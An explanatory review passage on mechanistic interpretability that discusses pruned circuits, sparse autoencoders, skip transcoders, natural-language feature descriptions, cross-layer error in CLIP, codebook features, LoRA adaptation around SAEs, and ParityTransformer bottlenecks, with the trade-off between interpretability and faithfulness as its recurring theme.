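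The fourth test checked how circuits generalise. In prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the right answer is the pronoun for the first person, here "him". All the prompts used for pruning had one male and one female name, so choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name works equally well on them. The full model was right 89% of the time on these mixed-gender prompts and 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it can't have relied on the opposite-gender rule.

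The author repeated the pruning 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 runs reached a low loss. Many of the circuits from these runs gave the correct pronoun almost no probability when the names had the same gender. The seed alone could determine which rule a circuit followed, much as purely end-to-end SAEs learned different features from different seeds.

### Why the pruned circuits can be so small

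The normalisation step before the final prediction, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size, partly explains this. Removing nodes shrinks the stream, so the step magnifies whatever is left. If the stream has length 10 in the full model and 2 in the circuit, a contribution of 1 towards the right answer counts five times as much in the circuit. When the author fixed the scaling factors at the full model's values, the circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. They generalised better to same-gender names in one model but worse in another, so fixing the factors doesn't fully solve the problem.

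The replication's pruning was also more lenient than the original method in one respect. Gao and colleagues replaced removed nodes with their average values, whereas the replication set them to zero because that usually gave smaller circuits. The replication's author later suspected that averages would have been more faithful, though they would have required about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. One commenter had generally found that averages gave smaller circuits. The four failures are therefore strong evidence against choosing circuits by size and task loss alone, but weaker evidence about the particular circuits in the original paper.

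### Tests that would reveal each substitution

In all three cases, a preference for fewer units favours a solution that has the same training loss as the original mechanism. The tests that could distinguish the two differ by case.

For the datapoint feature, inputs close to the repeated point are enough to reveal the different mechanism, and Jacobian matching makes the same comparison during training. Detecting the skipped step depends on which slopes one compares. When both pairs differ, the slopes of the final output with respect to $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are the same in the original network and the one-step formula, but the slope with respect to $e$ is 1 in the original and 0 in the formula. A Jacobian term for CLTs would therefore have to compare the slopes of each MLP's output with respect to that MLP's own input.

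Lange and colleagues recommend a related experiment on the original model, blocking what one layer passes to the next for the feature in question. The behaviour should persist if both layers only write the same feature, but fail if the later layer depends on an intermediate result from the earlier one. In a large model, researchers first need a candidate for the intermediate result, which per-layer transcoders can sometimes supply.

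The bridging losses that Hu and colleagues used could bring this idea into training. The original model would run the first layer, and the replacement would run the rest. If features before the switch could not write to layers after it, the toy network's CLT would have nothing to write in the second layer and would output 0 instead of 1. The same loss would also penalise the CLT for merging features that really are repeated, such as the Copenhagen features, and merging these is part of the reason for using a CLT.

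The same-gender prompts were revealing for pruned circuits because the author had thought of both rules in advance. Comparing each node's activity before and after pruning doesn't require guessing the rules. A check on whether a circuit contains the most important nodes is harder to interpret. The author ranked nodes by how much the loss rose when each was removed, and every circuit examined lacked many of the top 20. But many of the missing nodes were active on most inputs and may only have kept activations in their normal range.

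A commenter on the post proposed a stricter test, in which an optimiser searches for the most damaging subset of the discarded nodes to remove. Suppose the kept nodes add 2 to the correct token's logit, and two discarded nodes add 3 and −3. Removing both discarded nodes leaves the total at 2, so the circuit looks complete. Removing only the one that adds 3 brings the total to −1, which shows that the discarded nodes mattered. The optimiser has to use one removal scheme for a whole batch of inputs, because if it could choose separately for each input, it might exploit random noise and make even a faithful circuit fail.

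## What interpretability costs in faithfulness

A component with fewer active features is easier to read, but its output contains less of the original activation, so the model's predictions differ more from the original model's. Researchers usually plot this trade-off as a curve. Each point is one trained component, positioned by a measure of readability, such as the number of active features, and a measure of faithfulness, such as the increase in cross-entropy.

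### Reading a trade-off curve

An idealised case shows the typical shape. Suppose an activation is a sum of perpendicular features that account for 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on of its variance. If a component keeps the $k$ largest, the fraction of variance unexplained is

$$\text{FVU}(k) = 2^{-k}$$

Cutting the code from ten features to nine adds 0.1 percentage points to the unexplained variance, but cutting it from two to one adds 25. The gap between two components can therefore look large or negligible depending on how many features the code has.

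Curves can be compared at equal sparsity, where the better component has more faithful predictions, or at equal faithfulness, where it has fewer active features. For example, Braun and colleagues' end-to-end SAE matched a local SAE's cross-entropy with 27.5 active features instead of 69.4. Sometimes the curves cross, and neither component is better overall. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that Google's Gemma Scope transcoders had a higher replacement score than sparsified neurons at 10 to 100 active units, though their own TopK transcoders did not. But with every neuron active, the neurons are the original MLP and the score is exactly 1, which no transcoder is guaranteed to reach.

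A curve can improve without the component being better, because the component had an easier target. Hu and colleagues' transcoder adapters, for instance, could work with about one active feature per token because they only had to reproduce the difference between two MLPs. The curve can also improve because researchers changed the model so that it loses less performance when they insert the component. In both cases, the curve no longer measures how well the component explains the original computation.

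### A linear path beside the features

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, improved the curve by adding a second route from a transcoder's input to its output. Their skip transcoder computes

$$f(x) = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

The first term is an ordinary transcoder. The second is a linear map of the input, trained with everything else to minimise squared error. A transcoder with 32 active features can respond to small changes in its input along at most 32 directions, while a real MLP responds along many more. The linear map is added to supply a response in all directions.

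The researchers compared three components for the MLPs of Pythia-160M. Each component has 32,768 features, with 32 active per token. Guessing scores 50% on fuzzing and detection.

| Component | Fuzzing | Detection | Cross-entropy increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on the MLP's output | 74.6% | 70.2% | 1.10% |
| Transcoder | 85.4% | 78.7% | 1.23% |
| Skip transcoder | 86.4% | 80.9% | 0.73% |

The ordinary transcoder's features were easier to describe than the SAE's, but its predictions were slightly worse. The skip transcoder did better on both. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) adopted skip transcoders for this reason.

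Doubling the number of active features to 64 traded interpretability for faithfulness in the SAE, as expected. Its cross-entropy increase fell to 0.79% and its fuzzing score fell to 71.8%. The skip transcoder's cross-entropy increase fell to 0.59% with no loss in fuzzing or detection scores. The ordinary transcoder's rose to 1.46%, which allowing more active features should not cause, so single points on these trade-off curves are not very reliable.

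Skip transcoders also beat SAEs on two larger models, increasing cross-entropy by 1.00% rather than 1.50% on Llama 3.2 1B and by 0.53% rather than 1.60% on Gemma 2 2B. The Gemma comparison may be unfair to SAEs. At the four layers with published figures, the Gemma SAEs explained only 17–22% of the variance, compared with 58–93% for the Llama SAEs, so something may have gone wrong when the Gemma SAEs were trained.

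Paulo and colleagues say the linear path does not affect interpretability, but they scored only the sparse features. In Pythia-160M, the path is a 768 × 768 matrix of about 590,000 weights and is active on every token. Suppose the original MLP outputs a signal that a surname comes next, in proportion to how strongly its input indicates a title such as "Dr". This relation is linear, so the path could reproduce it without any feature being active. The list of active features would then not explain why the model predicted a surname.

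The path is still simpler than the MLP, because it does the same thing on every text. Its contribution to the effect of an earlier feature $i$ on a later feature $j$ is

$$z_i(x)\,\big(W_{\text{skip}}\, d_i\big) \cdot e_j$$

where only the feature's activity $z_i(x)$ depends on the text. One can therefore trace influence through the path, even though no description explains what it does there.

In effect, the path gives the features an easier target, since they only have to supply what a linear map can't. If the path were the original MLP itself, the error would be zero with no features at all. A linear path is far more limited, but Paulo and colleagues point out that adding the identity matrix to it turns the component into one for the whole residual stream. Most of the stream would then bypass the features, so it would no longer be fair to compare the number of active features with that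 of an ordinary residual-stream SAE. They suggest comparing the path with a direct linear approximation of the MLP, which would help show how much of the improvement comes from the path alone.

### Replacing activations with written descriptions

Even an accurate transcoder computes its feature activations numerically. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether written descriptions of the features could replace this computation. If a description captures when a feature is active, a reader with only the description and the text should be able to supply the activation.

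The researchers used a skip transcoder for the MLP in the sixth layer of Pythia-160M, again with 32 of 32,768 features active. A language model wrote a one-sentence description of each feature, and Llama 3 8B then rated how strongly the last token of a passage fitted each description. The researchers adjusted these ratings, kept the 32 highest, and passed them to the transcoder's decoder in place of the real activations. Testing 10,000 passages took 327 million ratings, because each feature needs a separate rating for each passage.

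Replacing the MLP with the transcoder, using real activations, raised the model's cross-entropy to about that of an earlier version of Pythia trained on 25% of the data. When all the activations came from descriptions, the cross-entropy was about that of a version trained on 10–15%. Setting the MLP's output to zero had a similar effect, so using the descriptions was almost no better than deleting the layer.

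The 25% figure can be consistent with the increase of less than 1% for the same kind of component in the table above, because a model's loss changes slowly over much of its training. A small percentage increase can therefore correspond to a lot of lost training. Similarly, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, cite an SAE that reduced the quality of GPT-4's predictions to about that of a model trained with 10% of the compute. The 25% figure is still rough, because the two tests used different text and the loss of the earlier versions did not fall steadily on the passages used to estimate it.

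The main problem was false alarms. On average, the ratings were correct for about 80% of inactive features. With 32,768 features, an error rate of 20% would switch on about 6,500 by mistake. Even an error rate of 1% would switch on about 330, ten times the correct number. The descriptions would need to rule out inactive features 99.9% of the time to produce no more false activations than real ones.

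The adjustment reduced false alarms by matching each feature's ratings to the distribution of its real activations. If a feature is active on one token in a thousand, only the highest thousandth of its ratings stay above zero. This removed many correct activations along with the false ones. It also gave the rewritten model information that the descriptions lack, namely how often and how strongly each feature is active. Without the adjustment, the model was about as bad as one that had barely begun training.

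Better calibration might improve the result somewhat. An average feature is active on only about ten of the 10,000 tokens used to fit the calibration. When Paulo and Belrose instead matched the ratings to the real distribution on the test passages, the rewritten model did better than one with the MLP deleted, but this matching uses information from the test. A stronger model than Llama 3 8B might also apply the descriptions more accurately.

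When only some features were replaced with their simulated values, choosing those with the best detection scores did less damage than choosing at random, so the scores measure something useful. But replacing random features this way was worse than switching them off. The descriptions convey roughly what a feature is about but leave out most of the detail that the model needs. An SAE on the residual stream at the same layer gave similar results.

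### Errors across layers

All of these figures are for replacing one layer. Replacing several is harder because each component after the first receives a slightly wrong input. In a simple model, each layer multiplies the existing error by $g$ and adds a new error $\epsilon$, so after $n$ layers the error is

$$e_n = \epsilon\,(1 + g + g^2 + \dots + g^{n-1})$$

If each of 12 layers adds an error of $\epsilon = 1\%$ and multiplies the error it receives by $g$, the total error is 12% when $g = 1$ but about 40% when $g = 1.2$. Training on the original model's activations doesn't prepare a component for errors from earlier layers, because its training inputs are all correct.

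Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, measured the effect in CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. Its image half is a 12-layer Transformer that cuts an image into patches, treats each as a token, and adds a class token that gathers information about the whole image. CLIP classifies the image by comparing the final class token with text for each category. The researchers trained a CLT on the original activations, then used it to replace the MLPs in more and more layers, either for the patches or for the class token. The table covers CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories.

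| Tokens with replaced MLPs | Layers | KL divergence | Changed predictions | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches | Last 2 | 0.002 | 2.5% | −0.13 |
| Patches | Last 5 | 0.079 | 15.0% | +0.05 |
| Patches | All 12 | 0.412 | 35.2% | −11.1 |
| Class token | Last 2 | 0.018 | 7.2% | −0.07 |
| Class token | All 12 | 0.034 | 10.4% | +0.07 |

Much of the drift does not show up in accuracy. Replacing the last five MLPs for the patches changed 15% of predictions but left accuracy almost the same, because about as many answers became right as became wrong. The paper's abstract emphasises that CLTs preserve accuracy and sometimes improve it, but the changed predictions are the more relevant measure for a component meant to explain the original model.

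The figures for the last two layers are very low partly because only one of the two patch replacements can affect the prediction. No attention step follows the final MLP, so its effect on the patches cannot reach the class token, and replacing only that MLP for the patches left accuracy exactly the same. The class-token replacements also leave most of the original computation in place, since the patches keep their own MLPs throughout.

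Errors in individual layers do not explain the pattern. Reconstruction was best in the first few layers and the last one, and worst around the eighth to tenth, where the CLT left about 14% of the variance unexplained. Yet when Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced the last five MLPs for all tokens, including the poorly reconstructed ones, accuracy was 62.1%, slightly above the original model's 61.7%. Accuracy fell to 54.8% when they replaced the last nine and to 51.1% when they replaced all 12.

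Accumulated error would produce this pattern, but so would patches mattering more in early layers, before the class token has gathered information from them. Every replacement continued to the last layer, so the results can't separate the two explanations. Replacing only the first few layers would help distinguish them. Ordinary per-layer transcoders had nearly the same problem, with an accuracy of 53.9% when they replaced all the layers.

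Researchers who trace circuits usually add each layer's reconstruction error back so that errors don't accumulate. Ameisen and colleagues did this with CLTs, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) does it with per-layer transcoders. This leaves part of every layer's output unexplained. The alternative is to let the model itself adjust to the bottleneck.

### Finetuning a model around codebooks

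An early version of this idea came from Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*. They placed a codebook, a list of learned vectors called codes, after attention heads, MLPs or both, in every layer of a trained Transformer. At each token, the codebook finds the $k$ codes that point most nearly in the same direction as the activation $a$, and replaces the activation with their sum:

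$$\hat a = \sum_{i \in S} c_i$$

Unlike an SAE feature, a code is either on or off, so information can't pass through small differences in its strength. They then finetuned the whole network on

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) + \lambda\,\|\hat a - a\|^2$$

with $\lambda = 1$. The first term is ordinary prediction of real text, and the second keeps the codes close to the activations they replace. In preliminary experiments, the researchers froze the network and trained only the codebooks on the second term, which worked much less well. The network evidently had to adapt for the codes to be sufficient.

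A test with artificial sequences shows the trade-off. The sequences moved between 100 states, each with only ten permitted successors. The original network made a permitted move 96.8% of the time. With codebooks on both attention and MLPs, the figure was 63.7% with one active code, 76.3% with four, 91.5% with 16 and 95.8% with 128, though codebook size also varied. The version with one active code still learned readable codes. Those for particular states had an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best matching neurons.

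On Wikipedia text, a model with 410 million parameters had a cross-entropy of 2.41 after finetuning without codebooks. Codebooks on attention with eight active codes raised this to 2.74, about the same as an ordinary model less than half the size (2.72 with 160 million parameters). Codebooks on the MLPs with 100 active codes raised it to 3.03.

Tamkin and colleagues also showed that the codes affect behaviour. Switching on codes for football in the attention layers raised the share of generated passages that mention football from 7.5% to 95%. But this is evidence about the finetuned model, not necessarily the original. Nothing in the loss compares the two models' predictions, and the second term compares the codes with activations that change during training. Finetuning could replace one way of predicting a word with another that passes more easily through the codes, and the loss would only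 measure whether the prediction improved.

### Adapting a model to an existing SAE

Chen and colleagues kept the original model's predictions as the target. They inserted a finished SAE and froze it, then trained small additions to the model's weights. With low-rank adaptation, a weight matrix $W$ stays fixed while training learns two narrow matrices $A$ and $B$:

$$Wx \;\rightarrow\; Wx + ABx$$

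The loss is the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of the adapted model with the SAE and those of the original model without it. End-to-end SAE training uses the same target, but here training updates the model instead of the SAE.

On Gemma 2 models, 15 million tokens of training closed 30–55% of the cross-entropy gap. If an SAE had raised the loss by 0.10, for example, the adapted model's loss would be 0.045–0.07 above the original model's. On Gemma 2 2B, the method reached a loss of 2.57 in 12 hours, including the time to train the SAE, while an end-to-end SAE took 243 hours. On Llama 3.2 1B, however, the end-to-end SAE eventually reached a lower loss.

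Most of these experiments adapted only the layers after the SAE. This left every feature's activations unchanged, so the features could not have become easier or harder to interpret. The curve improved only because the later layers learned to work with the SAE's output. A single adapter in the next layer achieved 88% of the gain, which fits Karvonen's finding that a simple linear correction removes much of an SAE's error. Predictions still got worse on 37% of tokens.

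The gains were largest when several SAEs were in the model at once. With three SAEs in Llama 3.1 8B, adaptation reduced cross-entropy from 3.55 to 2.45, and with seven, from 7.83 to 2.78. This reduction makes it possible to trace connections between features at different layers without adding reconstruction errors back.

The connections may exist only in the adapted model. Suppose the original model uses whether the subject is plural to choose between "is" and "are", and the SAE discards that information. The adapted layers might learn to use a feature for words like "many" and "several" instead. The two models would produce the same verb in most text, but removing the "many" feature would change only the adapted model's verb. A circuit diagram of the adapted model would therefore show the wrong cause for the original's choice.

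Chen and colleagues acknowledge that changing the model may be unacceptable for some uses. They reply that anyone who inserts an SAE has already changed the model, and that adaptation brings its predictions closer to the original's. Adaptation also moved the activations after the SAE slightly closer to the original ones, so the adapted layers did not reach the right output through very different activations. With the SAE removed, the adapted models scored about the same as the originals on general benchmarks. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from 49.3% to 50.0% for the 2B model and from 70.0% to 68.8% for the 9B model.

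These are good reasons to prefer the adapted model if an SAE has to stay in place while the model runs, but weaker reasons to trust its circuits as explanations of the original model, a question the researchers left for future work. Steering with four chosen SAE features raised the likelihood of related text slightly more in the adapted model than in the original. The researchers count this as an improvement, but it also means that a feature's measured effect in one model differs slightly from its effect in the other. Repeating each intervention in the original model would show which effects carry over.

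### Building the bottleneck in from the start

*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) trains the ParityTransformer from scratch with a sparse bottleneck before every MLP, so there is no original model for it to be faithful to. Its main training target is the actual next token, as for any language model. Some versions add a loss that rewards features for varying in strength, and a reconstruction loss that improved automated interpretability scores.

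Earlier designs of this kind were slow because each layer had to store and search a very large dictionary. The ParityTransformer doesn't learn its dictionary at all. It calculates each feature's direction from the feature's number, written in binary. Each coordinate is positive or negative depending on whether a certain subset of the binary digits contains an even or odd number of ones. The construction guarantees that any two directions in a model of width $d$ are nearly perpendicular:

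$$|\phi_i \cdot \phi_j| \;\le\; \frac{2}{\sqrt d} + \frac{1}{d}$$

For a width of 1,024, the limit is about 0.06. The features also form a hierarchy, and the encoder scores a feature only if one of its parents is active, so it doesn't have to search the full dictionary. The directions have no meaning at first, but Mack and colleagues hypothesize that almost any set of nearly perpendicular directions will become interpretable if the model has to pass information through only a few of them at a time.

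To match an ordinary model's loss, the ParityTransformer needed 6.7 times as many tokens at 1.3 billion parameters and 9.4 times as many at about 200 million. Each token also took 1.2 to 2.1 times as long. The researchers estimate the total training time at 8–14 times that of ordinary training at the larger size. The measured figures for the two-level models give about 8 times for the larger model and 14 times for the smaller. Both are far below the overhead of weight-sparse Transformers. However, the larger ordinary model had seen only 3 billion tokens, far fewer than developers normally use for a model of its size, so the overhead of matching a fully trained model is unknown.

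The ParityTransformer's features were no easier to describe than an SAE's, with an automated interpretability score of 0.796, compared with 0.859 and 0.891 for two kinds of SAE on an ordinary model of similar ability. The ParityTransformer did better on other tests. It had almost no feature absorption, in which a general feature such as "starts with L" fails to activate on "lion" because a more specific feature activates instead. On three well-studied tasks, changing the model's answer also took fewer edits to ParityTransformer features than to SAE features. But these edits were made in two different models, and the ParityTransformer might simply be easier to redirect.

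The bottleneck's main advantage is that the MLPs receive no input except through it. Anything an MLP responds to must therefore be in the sparse code, whereas an SAE trained afterwards may miss it or represent something the model never uses. This guarantee doesn't extend to the attention layers, which still read the full residual stream because bottlenecks there gave similar losses but noticeably less interpretable features. The MLPs themselves are ordinary dense layers, so the code shows what goes into them but not how they combine it. Features also vary in strength, so a weak activation can still carry information that a reader would overlook. The on-or-off codes of Tamkin and colleagues prevent this.

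For someone who plans to use the ParityTransformer itself, these features describe the model that produces the answers. They are much less useful for explaining an ordinary model already in use. Even if the ParityTransformer matched that model's loss on the same kind of text, this would not show that the two work alike, since Chlenski and colleagues found that models with similar answers often rely on different parts of the prompt.
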